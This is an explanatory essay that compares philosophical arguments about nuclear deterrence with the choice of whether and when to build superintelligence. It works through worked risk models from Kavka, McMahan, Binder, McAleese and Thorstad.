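Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Once each country could destroy the other, a threat to start a nuclear war became hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny discusses this problem using a British government pamphlet, which said that deterrence held firm because it would be madness for either side to attack the other. Kenny points out that if a country threatens to do something it calls madness, its rival must think it is either mad or lying.

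Weiner (2023) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with solving the problem. Schelling's answer was that a government can make threats in which "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". Leaders who would never choose a nuclear war can still frighten a rival by entering a crisis that might turn into one. If Schelling is right, deterrence depends partly on the chance of a war that nobody wants, and governments can't eliminate that chance without weakening the threat.

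Defenders of deterrence thought this chance was worth taking because the alternatives were a conventional war between great powers or domination by a hostile one. Governments still think so. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and nobody can force them to. Their leaders think disarming alone would destroy them politically. The Carnegie Endowment also criticises the many people who demand abolition without addressing these fears, and those who call for more weapons without fully admitting that a crisis could escalate by accident.

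### Kavka's choice between two disasters

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, develops an analysis he first published in 1980. He compares unilateral disarmament with minimum deterrence, which he thinks is far better than the superpowers' actual policies. For simplicity, he ignores every nuclear power except the two superpowers.

A superpower that gives up its nuclear weapons runs a greater risk of domination by its rival than it would run of nuclear war by keeping them, but nuclear war would be the worse disaster. Kavka thinks neither of the two best-known rules for such choices works well here.

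One way to choose is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the highest total. Suppose that keeping the weapons carries a 5% chance of nuclear war over fifty years, and disarming carries a 20% chance of domination. If domination counts as 100 units of harm and war as 300, the expected harms are 15 and 20, so the country should keep its weapons. If war counts as 500, they are 25 and 20, and it should disarm. It should also disarm if war counts as 300 but its probability is 8%, because the expected harm of keeping the weapons is then 24. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to know which case applies.

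Under maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, disarmament is the better choice because domination is better than nuclear war. This would be true even if the chance of war were one in a million and domination were nearly certain.

Kavka proposes the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster, even if that disaster would be worse. In the example, the chance of war under deterrence is 5% and the chance of domination after disarmament is 20%, so the country may keep its weapons. The country only needs to know that war is less likely than domination, not the exact percentages.

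The principle is plausible only for a narrow class of choices:

1. People can rank the outcomes and their probabilities, but have no reliable figures for either.
2. Every option carries a real risk of disaster, and all the possible disasters are far worse than anything people would normally accept.
3. The worst disaster is not vastly worse than the others.
4. The difference between the probabilities is large enough to matter.

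The third condition is the hardest to meet. It may be reasonable to choose a 5% chance of losing both legs over a 20% chance of losing one, but it is not reasonable to choose a 5% chance that everyone in a city dies over a 20% chance that one person does. Whether nuclear war is vastly worse than domination depends on whether the war would leave survivors and on how much weight people give to future generations.

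Kavka also argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Killing millions of civilians in retaliation for an attack would be wrong, yet intending to do so may prevent the attack. He compares this with an offer of a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, to anyone who at midnight intends to drink a mild poison the following afternoon. Forming the intention pays, but once the money has been paid there is no reason to drink. Critics reply that intending to do wrong is itself wrong.

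### Arguments for disarming

In *Immoral Risks*, Douglas Lackey summarises his utilitarian calculation against nuclear deterrence. He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed countries would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as an attack on a country that had disarmed. Deterrence is therefore justified only if it makes war less than a fifteenth as likely as an attack would be after disarmament. For example, if a disarmed country faced a 15% chance of attack, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 1%. Lackey didn't believe deterrence was that effective.

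Suppose the probability of nuclear war under deterrence is 5% and the probability of an attack after disarmament is 20%. Kavka's principle favours deterrence because 5% is lower, but Lackey's calculation favours disarmament because it puts the harm of nuclear war at more than four times that of such an attack. Kavka and Lackey could agree on both probabilities and still disagree about how much more the worse disaster should count.

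Lackey also thinks a government may threaten to retaliate only if it is nearly certain that deterrence will succeed, because retaliation would be so terrible. Kavka answers that the acceptable risk also depends on how terrible the attack that deterrence prevents would be. This seems right, but it supports deterring a nuclear attack much more than it supports using nuclear weapons against smaller threats.

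#### McMahan on "red or dead"

During the Cold War, people often asked whether it was better to be "red" or dead. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, Jefferson McMahan thinks this question is too narrow if it covers only what one person or country would prefer, because people in neutral countries and future generations also count. For people who don't yet exist, he argues, existing at all is far more important than being free of Soviet rule.

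Some people said they would rather die than live under Soviet rule. McMahan replies that they could still choose death under Soviet rule, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live. Survivors of a war would probably also lose the freedoms it was meant to protect. He cites the historian Michael Howard's view that any American government after a nuclear war would have to be authoritarian.

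McMahan's argument depends on a comparison of changes in probability, so it does not require domination to be unlikely. He says one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and no other effects are bad enough to outweigh the benefit.

Suppose that disarming lowers the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 3% and raises the chance of domination from 2% to 10%. The decrease is seven points and the increase is eight, so McMahan's rule favours disarming. Kavka's principle favours disarming only if it lowers the combined chance of the two disasters, which here rises from 12% to 13%. If the chance of war under deterrence is only 1%, disarming can lower it by at most one point. McMahan recognises that his rule would not then justify an eight-point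 rise in the chance of domination.

He therefore gives five reasons to think deterrence is likely to lead to war:

- Each side builds weapons that can destroy the other's weapons, which gives both a reason to strike first.
- Each side develops new technology for fear that the other will get it first.
- Someone may start a war by accident, most likely after a false warning of an attack.
- Nuclear arsenals encourage other countries to build their own.
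- Governments stir up fear and hatred of the enemy to win support for new weapons.

Several of these reasons also apply to Lackey's calculation, because they concern how well deterrence works. They are reasons to think the risk is substantial, but they don't measure it. A defender of deterrence could accept all five and still think that fear of retaliation prevents more wars than these pressures cause.

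Opponents also doubt that disarmament would lead to domination. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, reports the argument that Soviet leaders were paranoid rather than expansionist. If that was true, disarmament might have carried the lower risk of both disasters, in which case even Kavka's principle would have favoured it. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks every principle philosophers have proposed for such uncertain choices is controversial, and that some moral problems may have no solution.

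#### Guessed probabilities and the end of humanity

In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, first published during the Cold War, Goodin (2010) objects to relying on probabilities at all. He argues that nobody has observed enough nuclear crises to know how often deterrence fails, so its defenders are risking millions of lives on guesses. He would rather rule out nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries than rely on it being unlikely, and one side can rule it out by disarming.

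This works for a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, but it doesn't rule out a nuclear attack on the disarmed country. Whether to accept a greater chance of that attack still depends partly on probability. A disarmed country can also build new weapons in a later crisis, perhaps in a hurry.

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) gives the argument closest to the zero-risk rule. Schell grants that nobody knows whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction, but thinks people must act as if they knew it would. He argues that extinction, unlike any other loss, would leave nobody to recover or try again, and would prevent all later generations from existing. He concludes that humanity has no right to gamble with it, however good the odds.

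Schell's argument is a good reason to give extinction far more weight than other disasters, but treating any chance of extinction as a certainty makes it impossible to compare two options that both carry that risk. If disarmament might lead to a rushed nuclear arms race and then a war, Schell's rule would treat disarmament as certain extinction too. To choose between the two, he needs to estimate which is less likely to end in extinction, and he wanted to avoid making that estimate.

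#### The absolutist case

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez reject the comparison of disasters altogether. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, they argue that Western deterrence depended on a real intention to kill innocent people if it failed. They hold that this intention was wrong whatever it prevented, so Western governments had to disarm even if the result was Soviet domination. They also deny that anyone can measure the harms of war and of domination on a common scale.

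One way to escape this argument is to threaten only military targets. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan allows that a limited strike on a remote military base might not be intended to kill civilians and might be proportionate to its aim. Kavka discusses a similar policy, Scrupulous Retaliation, but doubts that it would deter as reliably. The enemy might move its most valuable bases into cities, and if a weaker threat made war more likely, it could increase the danger to the civilians it was meant to spare.

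Kenny also thinks no use of nuclear weapons could be both limited enough to be moral and terrible enough to deter. Square Leg, a British exercise in September 1980, simulated a Soviet attack in which no bombs fell on inner London and five hit targets around its edge. A study of the consequences estimated five million deaths in the London area within two months. Kenny thinks a similar Western attack on military and economic targets in eastern Europe would probably kill tens of millions.

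### Conditional acceptance and the prohibition treaty

Catholic leaders sought a position between Kavka's and that of Finnis and his co-authors. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself. In their pastoral letter of May 1983, the American bishops tolerated possessing nuclear weapons for a time but condemned almost any use of them. They also rejected attempts to gain nuclear superiority and plans for repeated strikes over a long period.

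Cardinal Basil Hume, writing in *The Times* later that year, accepted deterrence on similar terms, as a temporary expedient. He admitted that this seemed contradictory, because deterrence seems to require a willingness to use weapons that it would be wrong to use. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Quinlan, a British civil servant who supported deterrence, calls the American bishops' position flawed in both practice and logic. Kenny thinks that possessing the weapons without intending to use them is consistent, but doubts that this would still deter an enemy who knew there was no intention to use them.

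Accepting deterrence temporarily was a reasonable response to a danger that governments could not remove at once, but neither the pope nor the bishops gave a date by which that acceptance would end. The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still enough for a catastrophic war. In 2017, 34 years after the bishops' letter, Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use, and in Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral.

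Also in 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries, none of them nuclear-armed, had joined by late 2025. The treaty may strengthen the moral stigma against the weapons, but it doesn't bind the governments that could start a nuclear war. An AI treaty that the leading developers' home countries didn't join would have the same weakness.

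### What decades without nuclear war can show

Defenders of deterrence point out that no two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, despite hostility between them for most of the time since 1949. This is some evidence that deterrence works, but it is weaker than it may seem, because 77 years without one would be unsurprising even at a level of risk that few people would want to live with. The table assumes a constant annual chance of war.

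| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes an annual risk of 5% implausible. But that record is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now favor 0.1% by about two to one. The chance of nuclear war over the next century is more than six times higher at 1% than at 0.1%.

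Critics of deterrence point to near misses. In November 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. According to Weiner, such events can be read as evidence either that deterrence's safeguards work or that people have been lucky.

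Counting near misses isn't enough to choose between these readings, because the risk also depends on how likely each one was to become a war. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses in 77 years. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a war, the annual risk was about 1.3%, and humanity had a 35% chance of getting through all ten. If each had a 1% chance, the annual risk was about 0.13%, and the chance of getting through was 90%. Survival would not be surprising in either case. Historians can improve the estimate by studying, for example, what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, but his superiors might still have decided to wait.

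People have also predicted nuclear war with far too much confidence. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* cites the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called a nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". Similar arguments compare each year to a coin toss, and ten tosses will almost certainly produce at least one head. But the chance of war in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their capitals. If governments keep learning, the annual risk can fall fast enough that war never becomes certain.

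The risk can also rise. Rendall, writing in 2022, blames both NATO's expansion and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine for damaging the prospects of arms control. He argues that governments can't keep deterrence going forever and that people should stop concentrating on the low chance of nuclear war in the near future. He says the present situation "must end in disaster". That claim is too strong because it assumes the annual risk won't fall towards zero, but anyone relying on deterrence for centuries needs a reason to expect that risk to fall.

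At most, the record of nuclear deterrence shows that governments can live with one kind of extreme danger for several decades. Supporters of superintelligence can't use it as evidence that AI is safe. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no comparable record of surviving one, and near misses with weaker AI systems leave the same doubt about whether safeguards or luck prevented something worse.

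### Applying Kavka's principle to AI

Kavka's problem becomes simpler if extinction is the only disaster under consideration. Every possible disaster is then equally grave, so his principle amounts to the lowest-total rule, and the objection that he gives too little weight to the graver disaster does not apply.

But his principle requires people to know which option has the lower probability, so it can't settle the AI debate while they disagree about that. Estimates of the background risk alone run from about 0.1% to 9% a century. If the transition risk is 2%, building superintelligence might carry the lower total risk if the background risk is 9%, but the higher if it is 0.1%.

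When disasters short of extinction are included, the choice about AI has the same structure as the deterrence problem. Most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors, so abstaining from AI might carry a greater risk of a less severe disaster than building it would. Suppose that abstaining leaves a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and that superintelligence would prevent it but carries a 3% chance of extinction. Building would then make disaster less likely, but the expected deaths would be 240 million, compared with 80 million from abstaining, even without counting future generations.

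Kavka's principle should not be used here, because extinction would immediately kill ten times as many people as the other disaster. McMahan would also count all the people who would never exist. An argument for AI that relies on preventing ordinary catastrophes therefore needs a much lower transition risk than one that relies on preventing extinction.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

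#### Threatening and building

A nuclear deterrent works best if nobody uses it, whereas a superintelligence can't design a vaccine or shut down a dangerous laboratory until someone runs it. Running it also creates the risk of disaster, while the risk with deterrence is that the threat fails.

The two also involve different intentions. Kavka discusses Gerald Dworkin's example of two imaginary machines that can turn back half of an enemy's missiles. One sends them to cities that its owner has chosen, to deter an attack. The other can only send them back to where they came from, which may be near cities. Dworkin thinks only the second machine is permissible, because its owner doesn't use the danger to civilians as a means of defence. Kavka thinks both may be permissible if an attack is very unlikely and the benefits are large enough.

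An AI developer is more like the owner of the second machine. The possibility that superintelligence will kill everyone doesn't help it protect people, and the developer would gladly remove that possibility. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's case against deterrence therefore doesn't apply to AI, at least if developers don't use AI to threaten people. Opponents of AI can still argue that a company whose system kills people has killed them, even if the company didn't intend their deaths.

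#### Who bears the risk

Nuclear deterrence mainly protects the countries that have it and their allies, but a nuclear war could starve people in uninvolved countries. Dworkin argues that anyone who imposes such a risk must show the people exposed to it that they benefit overall. Kavka thinks this is too strict. Quarantines may not benefit the people they confine, and cars endanger people who don't drive, yet most people accept both because the benefits to others are large enough.

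Kavka's examples involve much smaller harms, usually from activities that elected governments regulate. An argument that justifies traffic may not justify endangering a neutral country's whole population without asking them. AI might meet Dworkin's requirement more easily than deterrence does, because a superintelligence that prevented pandemics could protect people everywhere. But this depends on the developers sharing that protection with everyone. If it went mainly to one country, people elsewhere would bear part of the risk and get little of the benefit, much like people in the neutral countries.

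#### Changing course

Nuclear risk lasts as long as the weapons exist, and governments can reduce it by dismantling them. South Africa gave up its small arsenal around 1990. The American bishops could sensibly tolerate deterrence for a limited time because a government that changed its mind could still disarm, at least in principle.

With superintelligence, much of the risk comes during the transition, and people who lose control of it may be unable to reverse the decision. A temporary licence makes sense for research that developers can stop, but not for releasing a system that nobody could switch off. Being able to reverse the policy was an important part of the moderate case for deterrence, so accepting that case doesn't commit someone to accepting the transition to superintelligence.

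The comparison is less favourable to deterrence in one respect, because the risk from deterrence has no natural end, whereas a successful superintelligence might remove most later risks. Someone who thinks humanity can't live with nuclear weapons forever might therefore prefer a single dangerous transition to centuries of deterrence.

#### Rivals

Governments fear falling behind in AI, as they do in nuclear weapons. McMahan describes superpowers that developed new weapons because their rivals might get them first, and much the same could be said of AI companies. But every nuclear-armed government knows that attacking another would probably lead to its own destruction. A government or company that thinks its superintelligence will be safe has no such reason to stop, even if everyone else thinks it will kill them all.

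In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare nuclear deterrence to what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage could deter even a country that isn't worried about losing control of its AI. However, a rival would have to notice the project in time, and AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch. Sabotaging another country's data centre might also start the war that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent.

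In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that countries should be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke an international ban, and to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. A nuclear war might leave survivors, but he doesn't expect superintelligence to leave any. His position is close to McMahan's, since he would accept a higher chance of the lesser disaster to reduce the chance of the greater one.

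#### Options in between

There were many policies between keeping existing arsenals and disarming completely, though public arguments about deterrence often presented only those two. McMahan concludes only that unilateral disarmament was better than American policy at the time, and says that keeping just enough weapons to deter a nuclear attack might be better than either. The political scientist Joseph Nye accepted deterrence conditionally and attached ten practical criteria for avoiding nuclear war, an approach Scott Sagan praises in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. People can use such criteria to judge whether a government is keeping the risk down, even if they disagree about whether it should have nuclear weapons.

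A compromise isn't always safer than the policies on either side of it. Kavka considers a government that keeps its weapons but doesn't decide in advance whether it would retaliate. This might deter present rivals, if they are cautious enough, but fail to deter a less cautious future leader. Kavka worries that governments would take too long to recognise the change, as the Western democracies did with Hitler. He wants a deterrent that works in a wide range of circumstances and never fails. Partial limits on AI have to meet a similar standard, because a limit that works only while every developer cooperates may fail when one of them has most to gain from breaking it.

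The best case for deterrence, which is Kavka's, also requires that anything milder than a threat to retaliate would probably fail to prevent an attack. Supporters of superintelligence who appeal to this precedent must likewise claim that narrower AI tools, public health measures and arms control could not provide most of the same protection. Kavka would have let a superpower keep a minimum deterrent but not the arsenal it actually had. Similarly, someone could prefer building superintelligence to a permanent ban and still object to how companies are building it.

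## How long to wait when waiting is also dangerous

A person who prefers building superintelligence to a permanent ban still has to decide when to build it. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pathogens. If the only aim is to avoid extinction, the best date is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving both the wait and the transition to superintelligence.

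### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from staying in a dangerous situation, so it grows with time. A step risk comes from a single change and doesn't grow just because people delay the change. A family living under an unstable cliff faces a state risk for every year it stays. If the only way out is to sail across a rough strait, the crossing is a step risk. Waiting makes sense if the family uses the time to build a better boat, but not if the boat will never improve.

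The transition risk from superintelligence is a step risk, while dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids are state risks. Some other dangers are harder to classify. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the arrival of technologies such as synthetic biology as further step risks. AI can also pose a state risk before anyone builds superintelligence. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that slower research means more months at each level of AI capability. If dangerous AI systems stay in use during a pause, the risk from them is one of the risks of waiting.

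### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. It assumes that humanity can build superintelligence whenever it chooses. If the transition goes well, all extinction risk ends, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. The model needs three numbers:

- λ is the background hazard rate per year.
- r₀ is the transition risk if humanity builds superintelligence today.
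- γ is the rate per year at which safety work reduces the transition risk.

After a wait of t years, the transition risk is r = r₀e^(−γt), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−λt). The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is therefore e^(−λt)(1 − r).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the transition risk at a rate of γr per year. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard, but this makes a difference only if the transition would have gone well, which has probability 1 − r. The cost of waiting is therefore λ(1 − r) per year. Waiting pays as long as γr is greater than λ(1 − r), which is the same as:

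r > λ / (λ + γ)

Humanity should build superintelligence once the transition risk has fallen to this threshold. The wait is (1/γ) × ln[r₀(λ + γ)/λ] years, or zero if the risk is already below the threshold.

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the transition risk is 10% today, it takes about 23 years to fall to that level. Waiting that long gives a total risk of about 3.3%, compared with 10% for building at once and 9.5% for waiting a century. The date doesn't have to be exact, because any wait between 15 and 35 years keeps the total below 4%.

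The threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous superintelligence would be today. Someone who puts the current transition risk at 95% and someone who puts it at 10% should both wait until the risk falls to 1%, which would take about 46 years in the first case and 23 in the second.

The background hazard matters much more. The table keeps the starting risk at 10% and safety progress at 10% a year.

| Background hazard per year | Transition risk at which to build | Wait | Total risk |
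|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural dangers only) | 0.001% | 91 years | 0.01% |
| 0.001% (about 0.1% a century) | 0.01% | 69 years | 0.08% |
| 0.1% (about Ord's 9% a century) | 1% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 1% (about 63% a century) | 9% | 1 year | Just under 10% |

If natural dangers were the only background risk, humanity could reasonably wait at least 91 years, since the natural extinction rate is at most one in 870,000 per year. Almost all the urgency therefore comes from human-made dangers. Each tenfold cut in the background hazard adds about 23 years to the wait, so arms control and pandemic defences would allow more time for AI safety work as well as saving lives directly.

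Misjudging the background hazard can add a lot of risk. Suppose humanity waits twenty years because it thinks the hazard is 0.1% a year. If the hazard is actually 1%, the total risk is about 19%, nearly twice the risk of building at once. If only natural hazards exist, the total is about 1.4%, and a longer wait would have brought it close to zero. But a hazard of 1% a year is about ten times Ord's estimate, which was already high compared with the superforecasters'. Someone who wants to build superintelligence within a year for the sake of human survival has to assume that the background hazard is very high or that safety progress will be very slow.

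A government that fears for its own survival may accept more risk than is right for humanity as a whole. If it faces a 1% chance of destruction each year, it would accept a 9% risk from the transition to superintelligence, although the right limit for humanity might be 1%. A new safety technique could even do harm if it made superintelligence just safe enough for a government to go ahead when it would otherwise have held back.

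### What the model leaves out by counting only permanent safety

With a constant background hazard, humanity will eventually die out if it never builds superintelligence. In the model, building it at some point is therefore always better than never building it, however dangerous the transition is. If safety research achieves nothing, γ is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. Building at once is then the best choice in the model, even with a 90% chance of killing everyone, because a 10% chance of permanent safety is better than none.

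Few people would accept that gamble. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without superintelligence, and the risk of extinction over the next two centuries would be about 18%. The model places no value on the years before extinction because it counts only permanent survival. It is more useful for choosing between dates while safety is improving than for deciding whether to take a gamble whose odds will never improve.

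The results assume that humanity can build superintelligence at any time. If nobody can build it for another ten years, and safety research advances at the assumed rate in the meantime, only 13 years of the 23-year wait are a deliberate delay.

### McAleese's estimate and the price of a year's delay

McAleese made the same comparison using numerical estimates. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He then added up Ord's figures for the state risks of nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural dangers, and got about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

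At McAleese's figure of 0.003% a year, state risks would add only 0.15% over fifty years, so his figures support a wait of about that long. Over 1,000 years they would add about 3%, which is thirty times the 0.1% transition risk at which he would consider the safety problem solved. That is too much to support his conclusion that humanity could wait 1,000 years without a significant build-up of risk if state risks were the only other danger.

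He found that the step risks from other technologies add much more to the danger of waiting. Using Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, he put these risks at about 8% over the century. If they are spread evenly, the total background hazard is about 0.09% a year, still far below the one percentage point of risk that a year of safety work removes. Waiting fifty years would then carry a total risk of about 4.3%, compared with 50% for building at once.

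Step risks may not be spread evenly over time. If a dangerous biotechnology is due in twenty years, building superintelligence first might give humanity its help in facing that danger. McAleese calls this the reordering strategy, and its main problem is that it leaves less time for safety research. By his estimates, building superintelligence twenty years earlier, so that it comes before a technology that carries an 8% risk, would add about 20 percentage points to the transition risk. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which changes the order without losing time for safety work. But he recognises that this needs international coordination that may be hard to achieve.

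In an online debate about pausing AI, one commenter suggested a simpler rule, under which a year's pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. A background hazard of 0.1% a year would give the same threshold, but the commenter's reasoning was different. The commenter assumed that the American government was already taking strong action on AI safety, and put the chance of a shock that would disrupt this at about 1% a year. After a war or pandemic, for example, less careful people might build superintelligence.

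If such a shock adds ten percentage points to the transition risk, a 1% annual chance of it adds 0.1 points of risk for each year of waiting, even if the shock kills nobody. McAleese similarly worries that war or climate change could damage the international cooperation that safe development needs. The background hazard in Binder's model should therefore include some events that leave humanity alive but less able to manage AI. This makes waiting riskier than the estimates of extinction risk alone suggest.

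The commenter still favoured a pause, because a well-timed five-year pause might halve the risk from AI. If the risk started at 10%, it would fall by one percentage point a year, ten times the risk added by each year of waiting. Another participant doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. They disagreed mainly about how quickly a delay would make AI safer, and neither had a measurement to settle it.

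### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

Binder's model assumes that a successful superintelligence removes all later extinction risk. If it instead leaves a hazard of μ a year, the λ in the threshold becomes λ − μ, because waiting forgoes only the protection that superintelligence would have provided. A superintelligence that halved a hazard of 0.1% a year would give a threshold of about 0.5% and a wait of 30 years instead of 23. One that removed only a tenth of the hazard would justify a wait of 46 years. If survival is the only aim, there would be no reason to build one that removed none.

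The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the expectation of lasting safety more generally. He calls it the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Many people who want to reduce existential risk rely on this hypothesis, often without defending it. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that without it, a high level of risk makes reducing that risk *less* valuable.

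If extinction risk is 20% every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1% every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because the later risks remain. Surviving this century secures a very long future only if those later risks also disappear.

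Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concluded that the arguments for a time of perils that don't appeal to AI are too weak. Superintelligence remains an important candidate for ending the danger, but somebody still has to show that it would. It might cure diseases and prevent wars, yet leave humanity exposed to its own successors. A supporter of early development who says that every year of delay adds extinction risk therefore needs evidence about the world after the transition as well as today's dangers.

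One reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that even a constant hazard might be much lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his work on climate change. It cites Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. If so, humanity could last 10,000 years on average even if the time of perils never ended, and reducing extinction risk would be more valuable than Thorstad's argument implies. But a lower background hazard makes superintelligence less urgent. At 0.01% a year, with the other numbers unchanged, Binder's rule gives a recommended wait of about 46 years.

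### Whether time makes superintelligence safer

The assumed rate of safety progress, 10% a year, is only an illustration. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models rules for slowing AI development, notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

Slower progress doesn't always mean a longer wait. The table keeps the starting risk at 10% and the background hazard at 0.1% a year.

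| Safety progress per year | Transition risk at which to build | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 15 years |
| 10% | 1% | 23 years |
| 5% | 2% | 33 years |
| 2% | 4.8% | 37 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10 years |
| 0.9% or less | 10% or more | None |

If safety research progresses quickly, a short pause is enough to reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level. If it progresses very slowly, waiting reduces that risk by too little to make up for the background risk during the wait. Pessimism about safety research can therefore support either a longer pause or no pause. Someone who expects progress of 2% a year should want a longer pause than someone who expects 10%, but someone who expects almost no progress has no reason to pause for research, though they may have a good reason to oppose building superintelligence at all.

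Progress could also stop before the risk gets close to zero. If the transition risk can never fall below 2%, the best wait is still about 21 years, but the total risk is 5% instead of 3.3%.

Waiting could even increase the transition risk. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computers keep getting cheaper while nobody builds superintelligence. More companies and countries could then afford to build it, including some that couldn't pay for proper safety work, and a ban would become harder to enforce every year. Slowing chip development could limit this problem but would require another difficult agreement.

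The kind of research that continues during a delay also matters. McAleese expects safety work to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will have a better idea of what kind of system they need to make safe. If he is right, a ten-year delay shortly before superintelligence could reduce the risk more than an earlier delay of the same length. On the other hand, a delay of decades might allow genetic engineering to produce more capable researchers. McAleese thinks this could help safety more than it speeds up AI, but he is not sure.

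### If the background hazard changes

Binder's calculation keeps the background hazard constant, but Bostrom expects it to grow as other powerful technologies appear. If the hazard jumped from 0.1% to 1% a year after fifteen years, perhaps because many people had learned to make dangerous pathogens, the best time to build would be just before the jump. The transition risk would then be about 2.2%, and the total risk about 3.7%. The expected jump shortens the wait by eight years but doesn't justify building immediately.

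More surprisingly, the best wait doubles to about 46 years in the earlier example, where the background hazard starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year. The total risk is then about 1.9%, barely below the 2% risk of never building superintelligence. The claim that abstaining must eventually end in extinction holds only if the background hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and governments partly control how fast it falls.

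### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

Binder's model delays one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the speed of technological progress as a whole affects humanity's chance of survival. They start with pure state risk, where the hazard depends only on what technology exists. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard at that level, the total hazard over all time is:

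X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Humanity's chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the annual hazard at each level of technology, A, divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt, and added up across all levels. Faster growth lowers X by reducing the time spent at each dangerous level. For example, if a stage carries a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, the total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 200 years and 9.5% if it lasts 100. Stopping at that stage would eventually lead to extinction. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long either, because humanity would have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs.

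This works only if the world eventually becomes safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall, even if each new technology is dangerous. Whether it falls fast enough for humanity to have a long future depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

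In their illustrative simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In the earlier example from Binder's model, ten years of safety work reduces the transition risk from 10% to 3.7%. Both examples use invented or loosely chosen numbers, but they show that speeding up general progress could help much less than making one dangerous transition safer.

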